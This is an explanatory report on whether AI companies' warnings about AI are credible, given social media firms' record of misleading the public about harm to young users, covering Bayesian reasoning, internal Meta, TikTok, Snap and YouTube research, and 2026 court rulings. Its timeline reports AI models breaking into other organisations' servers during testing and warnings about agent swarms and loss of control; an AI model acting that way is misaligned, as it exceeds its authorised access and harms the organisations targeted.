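# Are technology companies' warnings about AI credible, given their record on harm from consumer products?

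## What do companies say about the dangers of their products, and what makes a statement credible?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publicly say that these systems could become dangerous, and several of their leaders say human extinction is possible. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Over the same years, courts and regulators have examined what technology companies told the public about harm to young people from social media and video games, and have found that some companies misled the public. Some of the companies in those cases now build AI.

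The record on consumer products is mostly one of false reassurance, in which companies described a product as safe while they had reason to doubt it. The AI statements that now draw most attention, by contrast, are warnings of danger. A company's history of hiding harm is a reason to doubt its reassurances, but is not enough on its own to justify doubting its warnings.

### Four kinds of statement

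An assurance is a company's statement that its product is safe or that a safeguard works. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave one in September 2026 about Muse, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to ensure its safety and security, according to ABC News's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

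A warning is a statement that a company's product, or technology like it, is or may become dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

A disclosure gives specific facts about a product, such as test results, usage figures or internal research. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

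In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents.

A single text often mixes these kinds of statement. Amodei's essay contains a warning about what AI agents might do within a year, the commitment on evaluators, and a reminder that Anthropic had had incidents of its own. Zuckerberg gave the assurance about Muse but also claimed that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. That second assurance is about an industry, so testing any one product could not settle it.

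Outsiders have to check each kind of statement differently. Disclosures are the easiest to check because other people may know the same details. For example, the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into could contradict its account. Once a commitment falls due, anyone can compare what the company promised with what it did. Checking an assurance usually requires tests or internal documents that the company controls. It may take years to learn whether a warning about the future was right, and if people take precautions because of it, the absence of harm does not show that the warning was wrong.

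### Lies, mistakes and omissions

A misleading speaker may be lying, mistaken, or leaving out something important. Arguments about AI warnings often address only one of these possibilities. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt (quoted in Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). If Coxon is right, the warnings are not lies, but they could still be mistaken. Amodei, for example, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He could make that forecast in good faith and still be wrong.

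Omission is harder to spot because every sentence of the statement may be true. Some observers of the hacking incidents of summer 2026 pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails on the OpenAI and Anthropic models involved, ABC News noted. Anyone who heard about the break-ins but not the guardrails would get an exaggerated idea of what the models do in ordinary use. Omission can also make a product look safer than it is. For instance, a social network might publish how much harmful material it removed but not how much of it children had already seen.

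The main reason to doubt a company's statement depends partly on whether it concerns the present or the future. A company usually knows more than anyone else about a product it already sells, so when it gives a false assurance about that product, deceit or omission is often a more likely explanation than ignorance. It knows much less about systems that nobody has built yet, so honest error is the greater concern with statements about them, and proof that the speaker is sincere does little to reduce that concern.

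### What a statement is worth

Credibility, as the word is used here, means how far hearing a statement should change a listener's belief, given how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns this into a calculation. For a warning about a product it reads:

P(harmful | warning) = P(warning | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(warning)

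The upright bar means "given". The left side is the chance that the product is harmful once the listener has heard the warning. P(harmful), the prior, is the chance the listener assigned to harm before hearing the warning.

Suppose 20% of a firm's products are harmful. The firm warns the public about 10% of its harmful products and 2% of its harmless ones, and assures the public that the rest are safe. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company. Of 1,000 products, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless. The firm warns about 20 of the harmful products and 16 of the harmless ones, so 20 of its 36 warnings are correct. A warning therefore raises the chance that a product is harmful from 20% to about 56%. Of the 964 products that come with an assurance, 180 are harmful, so an assurance lowers the chance only to about 19%.

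If the firm gained something from sounding dangerous, it might warn about 8% of its harmless products. It would still issue 20 correct warnings, but also 64 false ones, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance of harm only to about 24%. If the firm warned about harmless products as often as harmful ones, its warnings would carry no information, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

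To see the effect of a record of concealment, suppose two firms run the same internal tests, which raise an alarm about 90% of harmful products and 18% of harmless ones. One firm is candid and publishes every alarm. The other firm's managers publish only one alarm in nine, so it warns about 10% of harmful products and 2% of harmless ones, as in the first example.

| Firm | Warns if harmful | Warns if harmless | Chance of harm after a warning | Chance of harm after an assurance |
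|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes every alarm | 90% | 18% | 56% | 3% |
| Publishes one alarm in nine | 10% | 2% | 56% | 19% |
| Hides most harm but gains from sounding dangerous | 10% | 8% | 24% | 20% |

A candid firm's assurance is strong evidence that a product is safe. A secretive firm's assurance is almost no evidence, because its managers give it whether or not the product passed its tests. But the secretive firm's warnings are exactly as strong as evidence of danger as the candid firm's. A record of hiding harm therefore discredits a firm's assurances, but discredits its warnings only if the firm profits from them. This assumes that managers suppress sound and unsound alarms alike. If they suppress the best-founded alarms first, the few that get out will be weaker evidence.

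So a warning's credibility depends most on how often the firm would warn if there were nothing to fear, which a record of false reassurance does not show. Honest mistakes make such false warnings more common, and so does any benefit the firm gets from alarm. Commentators disagree about whether AI companies benefit. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that talk of extinction helps to sell the technology as powerful, while Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects that explanation.

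A second company's warning adds more evidence when it is independent of the first. If two secretive firms independently warned about the same product, the chance of harm would rise from 20% to about 86%. The second warning would add less, and sometimes nothing, if both firms were reacting to the same incident or had the same motive to raise alarm.

### Which company has which record

The record on harm to young people belongs to particular companies, and only some of them build the AI systems now under discussion.

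| Company | Social network or game platform | Part in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram | Builds its own models and the Muse agent |
| Google | YouTube | Owns Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Never ran a large social network | Makes ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Never ran a large social network | Makes Claude |
| Roblox | Roblox, a platform for games that its users build | Not among the laboratories issuing warnings |
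| Epic Games | Fortnite | Not among the laboratories issuing warnings |

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also belongs in the mixed group with Meta and Google, since the social network X is part of the same business.

Meta has offered assurances about AI, while Google has issued warnings. A poor consumer record directly weakens assurances like those Zuckerberg gave in September 2026. Google's warnings have come from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. What Google told parents about YouTube is relevant to his warnings only insofar as Google might gain from them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have issued the starkest warnings, have no social media record to hold against them. A listener can use other firms' conduct as a guide to how companies behave under commercial pressure, but that is an argument by analogy. The game companies' record,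 which shows how firms have described risks to children and labelled their products, is even less relevant because those firms have no part in the AI warnings.

### AI companies' warnings, 2023 to 2026

Some of the people now warning about AI did so before they ran AI companies. Alexander documents that in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Large-scale public warnings began with two open letters in 2023.

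- March 2023: AI researchers and executives called for a moratorium on developing more powerful systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed.
- May 2023: Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
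- July 2023: Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.
- 2025: Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.
- January 2026: Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of 20,000 words by the count of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Humanity, he wrote in a passage that Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".
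- April 2026: Anthropic warned of the hacking abilities of a new model, Claude Mythos.
- July and August 2026: OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and called this a "significant security incident". Anthropic made its own disclosure days later, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, a few days after Coxon's departure, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In 2023, Amodei wrote, slowing down had made little sense to him, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave.
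- 13 to 15 September 2026: Hassabis said that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Altman, who also backed the proposal, named two outcomes to avoid: humans losing control of AI, and AI concentrating enormous power in one person, company or country. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported his post. Zuckerberg dissented on 15 September, arguing that competition and liability already give each company reason enough to act on safety by itself, in the summary of CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026).
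- 23 September 2026: Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. He also told the council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.
- 14 October 2026: Hassabis described the year's hacking incidents as "early warning shots" at a summit in Dublin, which The Irish Times covered in *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Today's systems are not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, he said, but bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security does not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).
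- November 2026: Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance that misaligned AI would end or upend ordinary people's lives within a year at "maybe 20 percent". He was giving his own view, in a lecture that Wilkins (2026) described in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

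## What did social media companies know about harm to young users, and what did they tell the public?

Most of what outsiders know about social media companies' internal research comes from documents that the companies did not intend to publish. Employees leaked some, and lawyers obtained others through investigations by state attorneys general or through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents.

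| Material | How it reached the public | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram research, 2019 to 2021 | Leak by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, 2021 | Haugen and newspaper reporters |
| Survey of bad experiences on Instagram, 2021 | Arturo Béjar, a former Meta consultant, 2023; court exhibit, 2024 | Béjar, then lawyers |
| Meta's research on children in virtual reality | Former employees' disclosures to Congress, 2025 | The former employees |
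| Project Mercury, Meta's study of people who quit Facebook | Discovery in a lawsuit by US school districts, 2025 | The districts' lawyers |
| TikTok's figures on habit and time limits | Kentucky's lawsuit, 2024 | The state's lawyers |
| Snap's count of sextortion reports | New Mexico's lawsuit, 2024 | The state's lawyers |
| YouTube's internal documents | Trial in Los Angeles, 2026 | The plaintiff's lawyers |

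Everyone cited in the right-hand column had a reason to pick the most damaging passages. One court filing alone, described in Katzenberger's *We're basically pushers*, runs to 5,807 pages, in which four experts examine documents from Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The headline quotes an employee comparing social media with drug dealing, which shows how some staff talked but is not a research finding. Campaigners then make their own selection from the passages the lawyers chose. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which lobbies for regulation, compiled a widely used list of the exhibits, although The Verge also reviewed the documents independently, according to Briefly's *Internal chats show how social media companies discussed teen engagement*.

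The selection of documents that become public can also favour a company. A firm that does little research leaves few embarrassing documents, so Meta may look worst partly because it did more research. Settling also keeps a company's documents from being read out at trial, and TikTok and Snap both settled just before the Los Angeles case began, as The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) reported.

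### The "one in three teen girls" figure

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began the Facebook Files, a series of articles on the documents Haugen had copied. (Facebook, the company, renamed itself Meta that October.) *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Other news outlets often repeated the figure as a finding about teenage girls in general.

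The survey behind it was much narrower. Two weeks after the article, the company released the slides with its own comments, as Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, and the comments explain how the researchers arrived at the number:

1. They surveyed Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries. Fewer than 4,000 of the respondents were teenagers.
2. They asked each person six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a list of hard experiences such as loneliness or family stress. The experience had to fall within the past 30 days but could have happened anywhere, on Instagram or off it.
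3. Anyone who said yes at least once got a set of further questions about one of those experiences.
4. One of the further questions was whether Instagram had made the experience better, made it worse or had no impact.

Fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries reached the questions about body image. Of these, 22% said Instagram made their body image issues better, 45.5% said it made no difference, and about a third said it made them worse. "One in three" therefore refers only to teenage girls who had reported a body image problem in the past month and whom the researchers then asked about it, and a third of that group is fewer than 50 girls. Even with a random sample of 150, the true share among girls with such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 40%, and the company said the sample was not random.

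In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research complained that the Journal had not made this distinction explicit (Raychoudhury, 2021). But the reporters had written that the slide summarised research "about teen girls who experience the issues", a qualification that Facebook's own researcher had left out of the slide's headline.

One internal Facebook presentation reported that, among teenage users who had suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram. Those percentages came from only 16 respondents in a survey of about 2,600. According to comments Facebook added to a second set of slides, the researchers had excluded everyone who had experienced problems but did not think any had started on Instagram, and this alone roughly doubled the percentages.

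According to a third slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". The finding came from focus groups of 40 teenagers whom the company had recruited because they were already struggling. The moderators' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. Some of the teenagers may have raised the subject before the moderators did, but "unprompted" overstates how spontaneous the discussion was.

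All three numbers come from small samples, but the leak also included a large survey. Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries in February 2021, according to *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary of the leaked documents by the campaign group Fairplay. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram, compared with 33% of all respondents. Of the girls, 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies.

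Facebook's other main defence was that its research recorded teenagers' opinions of Instagram, not its effects. A teenager who believes that Instagram makes her unhappy may be wrong. Candice Odgers, a psychologist, said in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) that news coverage and adult disapproval prime teenagers to think social media is bad for them. This is a serious weakness, but the company relied on the same survey to reassure the public. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said that Instagram helped than said that it hurt. Those answers were opinions too, so they are equally weak evidence that Instagram helped.

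### What Facebook said while it held this research

Facebook's researchers gave five presentations on teenagers' mental health in the 18 months to spring 2021, and their work was cited in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg. When a congressional committee asked him about children and mental health in March 2021, he replied that, according to the research the company had seen, using social apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the research he had seen suggested the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

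Neither man said anything that the slides disproved. Many teenagers had told Facebook that Instagram helped them, and some outside studies had found only small average effects. But both men left out that the company's own researchers had repeatedly reported problems among a large minority of girls. Executives preferred to cite research from the Oxford Internet Institute that found little correlation between social media use and depression, but its lead researcher, Andrew Przybylski, was asking companies to open up their data.

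The clearest omission came in August 2021, when Facebook replied to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had written to Zuckerberg asking for the company's internal research on young people's mental health. The six-page reply included none of it. Facebook wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time is too much, and that it kept internal studies confidential to encourage frank discussion. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who had been warning about teenagers and social media for years, had met Mosseri and Instagram staff at the company's headquarters in January 2020. He told Wells and colleagues that nobody there suggested to him that Facebook had its own research showing a problem.

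Instagram was candid about the results of one experiment. After teenagers in focus groups said that "like" counts made them anxious, the company spent several years testing whether to hide them, in an experiment called Project Daisy. Hiding the counts produced no measurable change in well-being. Executives still urged Zuckerberg to offer the feature, arguing that press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cares about its users. When Instagram introduced it in May 2021, Mosseri publicly admitted that it had not changed much about how people felt.

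### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar ran the engineering teams responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He told a Senate subcommittee that after he returned, he concluded that senior managers were giving the public numbers that "grossly understated" what young users experienced (Béjar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*).

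Béjar objected to Meta's figures for "prevalence", the share of all views on the platform that go to posts breaking its rules. In November 2021 Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram. At that rate, a teenager who looks at 2,000 posts a week would come across about one case of rule-breaking bullying every week. Prevalence leaves out anything that upsets people without breaking a rule. Béjar's teams had found by 2015 that well over 90% of the problems users reported did not technically violate company policy.

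Instagram's well-being team therefore surveyed users directly in June and July 2021. The survey was called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. According to slides that lawyers later filed as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024), the team drew a random sample of users and asked each of them about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22. For each issue, people could answer that it had happened to them within the past week, longer ago, or never. The Record reported that about 238,000 people took part.

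On 5 October 2021, the day of Haugen's Senate testimony, Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other executives. He wrote that 51% of users had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week, that 1% of those users reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of the reported cases. He also wrote that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in that week.

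The 51% figure is based on a list of 22 issues that included seeing too many ads, having the app crash and feeling that too few people saw one's posts, so it doesn't measure serious harm. It also leaves out some bad experiences, because the researchers asked each person about only five issues.

The 24.4% figure used the wrong denominator. Béjar explained in notes to the documents he gave the Senate that the table he had received from company researchers counted only young people who had reported at least one bad experience (Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). In that age group, 54.1% had reported one, and 24.4% of 54.1% is about 13%. The research team later corrected the figure to 13%, which Béjar gave the senators in November 2023.

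Other results from the same survey came out later. Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram, according to a court filing described in Claims Journal (2026). Among users of all ages, most unwanted sexual advances came through private messages, and 94% came from someone the recipient did not know.

Meta objected, correctly, that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define "unwanted advances" precisely. The question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and some respondents may have counted a clumsy compliment. Mosseri said in a 2025 deposition that such surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that the company does not generally share their results. But asking users is the only practical way to learn whether an advance was unwanted, and Instagram's staff had designed the survey to track the company's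 progress every six months.

Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied to Béjar with sympathy, and Mosseri asked for a meeting. Béjar testified that Zuckerberg did not reply. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that when Béjar wanted to share the findings on the company's internal message board, communications and legal staff let him post only after he had removed all the survey data and described the problem as hypothetical. After Haugen's leak, Meta had also told employees to restrict access to research data and never to state that the company had a moral or legal duty to fix a problem. Such rules reduce the damage from future leaks, but they also mean that fewer employees know what the company's research found.

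### Project Mercury

Experiments can help separate what Instagram or Facebook does to people from what people believe it does, which surveys cannot do. In Project Mercury, which began in 2019, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result.

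The two sides disagree about why Meta stopped the study. The school districts suing Meta say it buried causal evidence of harm. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says the study was a pilot meant to find out whether researchers could overcome expectation effects. People who think Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better without it, and may report that they do whether or not anything has changed. In remarks reported by Legal Reader, Stone said the company stopped because the pilot failed to solve this problem.

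Expectation effects are a real problem in such experiments because participants know they have quit Facebook. Managers at the company blamed negative press coverage for the result. At least one researcher disagreed and argued that the study did point to a causal effect on social comparison, according to TechSpot. Another employee compared keeping quiet about the result to the tobacco industry's conduct. A one-week pilot with self-reported moods is too weak to support the plaintiffs' word "causal". But Meta's explanation accounts only for ending the study, not for withholding the result while publicising other self-reported results, such as those on the 11 problems that Instagram was said to ease.

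Meta's answer to Congress matters more here than whether the pilot was sound. In December 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use of its platform among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. The company answered "No". Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025) calls this a deliberate lie. The answer is defensible if the question is read narrowly. The Mercury result, as quoted, concerned people who quit Facebook, not teenage girls in particular, and Facebook later said that its surveys of teenagers could not measure correlations with mental health. But the one-word answer gave senators no indication that Facebook had done any of this research.

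### Children below the minimum age

Instagram requires its users to be at least 13. At the Los Angeles trial in early 2026, lawyers for a young woman known as Kaley showed the jury a Meta document containing the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that when the lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about the documents, he said that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He also asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. Years earlier, teenagers had told Instagram's own researchers that they wanted to spend less time on the app but could not stop themselves.

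The memo on 11-year-olds is awkward for Meta regardless of Instagram's effect on mental health, because the company could calculate how often they returned only if it had data on users its rules excluded.

The dispute over Meta's virtual reality headsets is partly about research that Meta allegedly prevented. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Béjar. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. He said a superior had ordered the researchers to delete the recording and the notes. Both witnesses said that Meta's lawyers had steered staff away from questions likely to produce evidence of harm to children. In 2023, the year of the German interview, Meta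 lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10 and presented parent-managed accounts as the safeguard.

Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The law and the studies exist, but neither contradicts the testimony about what happened to this interview. Because the recording is gone, outsiders have only the witnesses' accounts of its contents.

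### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024 and accidentally made some of the company's internal figures public, because reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the material the state had tried to black out in its complaint. TikTok had found that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers added that this could take less than 35 minutes, which is right only if every video lasts about eight seconds. They also wrote that an average user was then likely to be addicted, though TikTok had called it a habit.

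In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who would have to enter a passcode to keep using the app after that. It told the public that an earlier prompt had increased the use of its screen-time tools by 234%. Internally, it had found that the limit reduced the time teenagers spent on the app from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal, and one of the company's measures of success was better public trust through media coverage. TikTok replied that Kentucky had cherry-picked misleading quotes and taken outdated documents out of context, and pointed to its default limits as one of its safeguards.

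New Mexico's lawsuit led to a similar disclosure about Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. By November 2022, Snap's employees were discussing the roughly 10,000 reports users made every month of sextortion, which is blackmail in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The employees recognised that the true number of cases was probably much higher. It would be many times higher if victims on Snapchat report as rarely as the Instagram users in Béjar's email. Snap publicly described the app as a place to talk to close friends, designed to make it difficult for strangers to contact minors.

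In 2023, Snap did publish a survey of young people in six countries, in which about two-thirds said that they or their friends had been targeted in sextortion schemes online. But the survey covered all online services together, and a parent deciding whether to allow Snapchat would have learned more from Snap's own monthly count.

The evidence on YouTube concerns its design more than measured harm. In his opening statement in Los Angeles, Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, read from Google documents in which employees likened some of the company's products to a casino. In his closing argument, he used internal documents to argue that senior people at Google knew their product was hurting children. Google mainly answered that YouTube is a streaming platform, like television, and not a social network. Its lawyers also said that Kaley had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts,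 its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The jury sided with Kaley. The casino comparison suggests that Google understood why people keep watching, but it is not a measure of harm like Instagram's surveys, which recorded how many users reported bad experiences.

### False, selective or vague?

The clearest candidates for outright falsehood are the answer to the Senate in December 2020 and Meta's denials that its apps are addictive. Teenagers in focus groups had said they felt addicted, and an Instagram research manager had told colleagues this. Courthouse News reported that Meta's lawyer James Rouhandeh, in the case brought by state attorneys general, argued that the denials could not have been knowingly false because social media addiction was not a recognised medical condition when executives made them. That defence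 relies on the clinical meaning of addiction, but parents who heard the denials were more likely to understand the word as the teenagers did, to mean wanting to stop and being unable to.

Other statements were too vague to be false. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the states' case, called some of the alleged misrepresentations "quite generic", according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230*. Zuckerberg's statement that safety has always been a priority is similarly vague, because even a company with poor safeguards could say it.

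The companies misled the public most through selective statements. TikTok's 234% figure and Meta's prevalence figures were specific and, as far as anyone has shown, accurate, but each company kept private a second number that was more relevant to what parents wanted to know. Meta has continued to cite outside research selectively. Its representative Rachel Curran told Canadian members of parliament that the research on teenagers and social media was "really mixed", according to openparliament.ca. Many independent scientists would agree with her, but they had not seen Meta's unpublished studies.

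Some of the companies' safety measures have changed the products themselves. Since 2021 Meta has given teenagers separate Instagram accounts with stronger messaging and privacy protections, and it agreed to further changes when it settled with the states in August 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Critics, including former employees, call the earlier features window dressing.

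The companies' public errors and omissions nearly all made their products look safer than the internal evidence suggested. But the best-known errors inside Meta overstated the problem. The slide about one in three teenage girls, the percentages on suicidal thoughts and the 24.4% in Béjar's email were all too high, each time because somebody had left people out of the denominator. After correction, the figure in Béjar's email still means that about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance within a week. Meta had that figure in 2021, and the public learned it from Béjar two years later.

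## How firmly have the harm and the deception been established?

Whether social media harmed young people is a separate question from whether the companies misled the public about it. A company's internal documents can contradict its public statements without proving that its product made anyone ill. Courts have ruled on both questions, while psychologists and economists have mostly studied the harm and disagree about its size.

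Between March and October 2026, four American cases against Meta led to a verdict, a judgment or a settlement. Google was a co-defendant in one of them.

| Case | Outcome | On harm to young people | On deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict, 24 March, $375 million; judge's ruling, 6 August, $567 million | Judge: Meta substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis | Jury: Meta misled users about risks |
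| Los Angeles, K.G.M. | Jury verdict, 25 March, $6 million | Jury: Instagram and YouTube harmed one young woman | Jury: both companies failed to warn users |
| 47 states | Settlement, 26 August, up to $17.1 billion | No finding | No finding |
| New Mexico, privacy | Jury verdict, September; judge's penalty, 21 October, $25 billion | Not at issue | Jury: 26 wilful falsehoods |

All four were civil cases, in which the side that sues normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not.

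### What the two juries decided in March

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. He alleged that the company had described its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and outside experts, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). A jury heard the deception claims first, and a judge later decided the question of harm.

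The jury's $375 million penalty is the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had asked for about $2 billion, based on an estimate of 208,700 teenage users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*. Judge Bryan Biedscheid explained the count of violations in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The court had told jurors to work out how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if somebody had. The jurors therefore had to decide whether a proper warning would have changed what teenagers did, but not whether Instagram causes depression, and the 75,000 violations are not a count of separate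 lies or of children who became ill.

In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, Meta said it would appeal and that it is "clear about the challenges" of finding and removing harmful content. Biedscheid later rejected a similar argument, in which Meta pointed to its regular public reports. These contain the "prevalence" figures that Béjar criticised. The judge found the reports insufficient to inform users of the risks or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. The home page of Meta's website has no direct link to the section containing them, and an expert witness testified that the reports measure how well Meta detects problems, not how often users encounter them.

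The jury in Los Angeles had to decide about the illness of only one person, Kaley (K.G.M. in the court papers), who was 20 at the time of the verdict. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and that comparing herself with others and using beauty filters had led to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. The companies' lawyers pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

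According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the companies had created her problems. A juror who believed that abuse did more damage than Instagram could still answer yes, so the verdict is compatible with much of what the defence said about her childhood.

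The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and found Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported that part of the case was failure to warn, the legal claim that a maker knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users. A company can therefore lose on this claim without having lied. The punitive damages are more serious, because California law permits them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

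Google announced an appeal on the day of the verdict, and Meta said it was considering its options. The trial was a test case for about 2,000 similar lawsuits, so other juries will hear some of the same evidence about the products, but from plaintiffs with very different life stories.

### How the New Mexico judge reached his finding on cause

Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. He adopted an analogy Meta's own lawyers proposed, in which the platforms are a factory and the harm to children is its pollution. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* distinguishes this money, which is meant to clean up continuing harm, from the jury's fine for past conduct.

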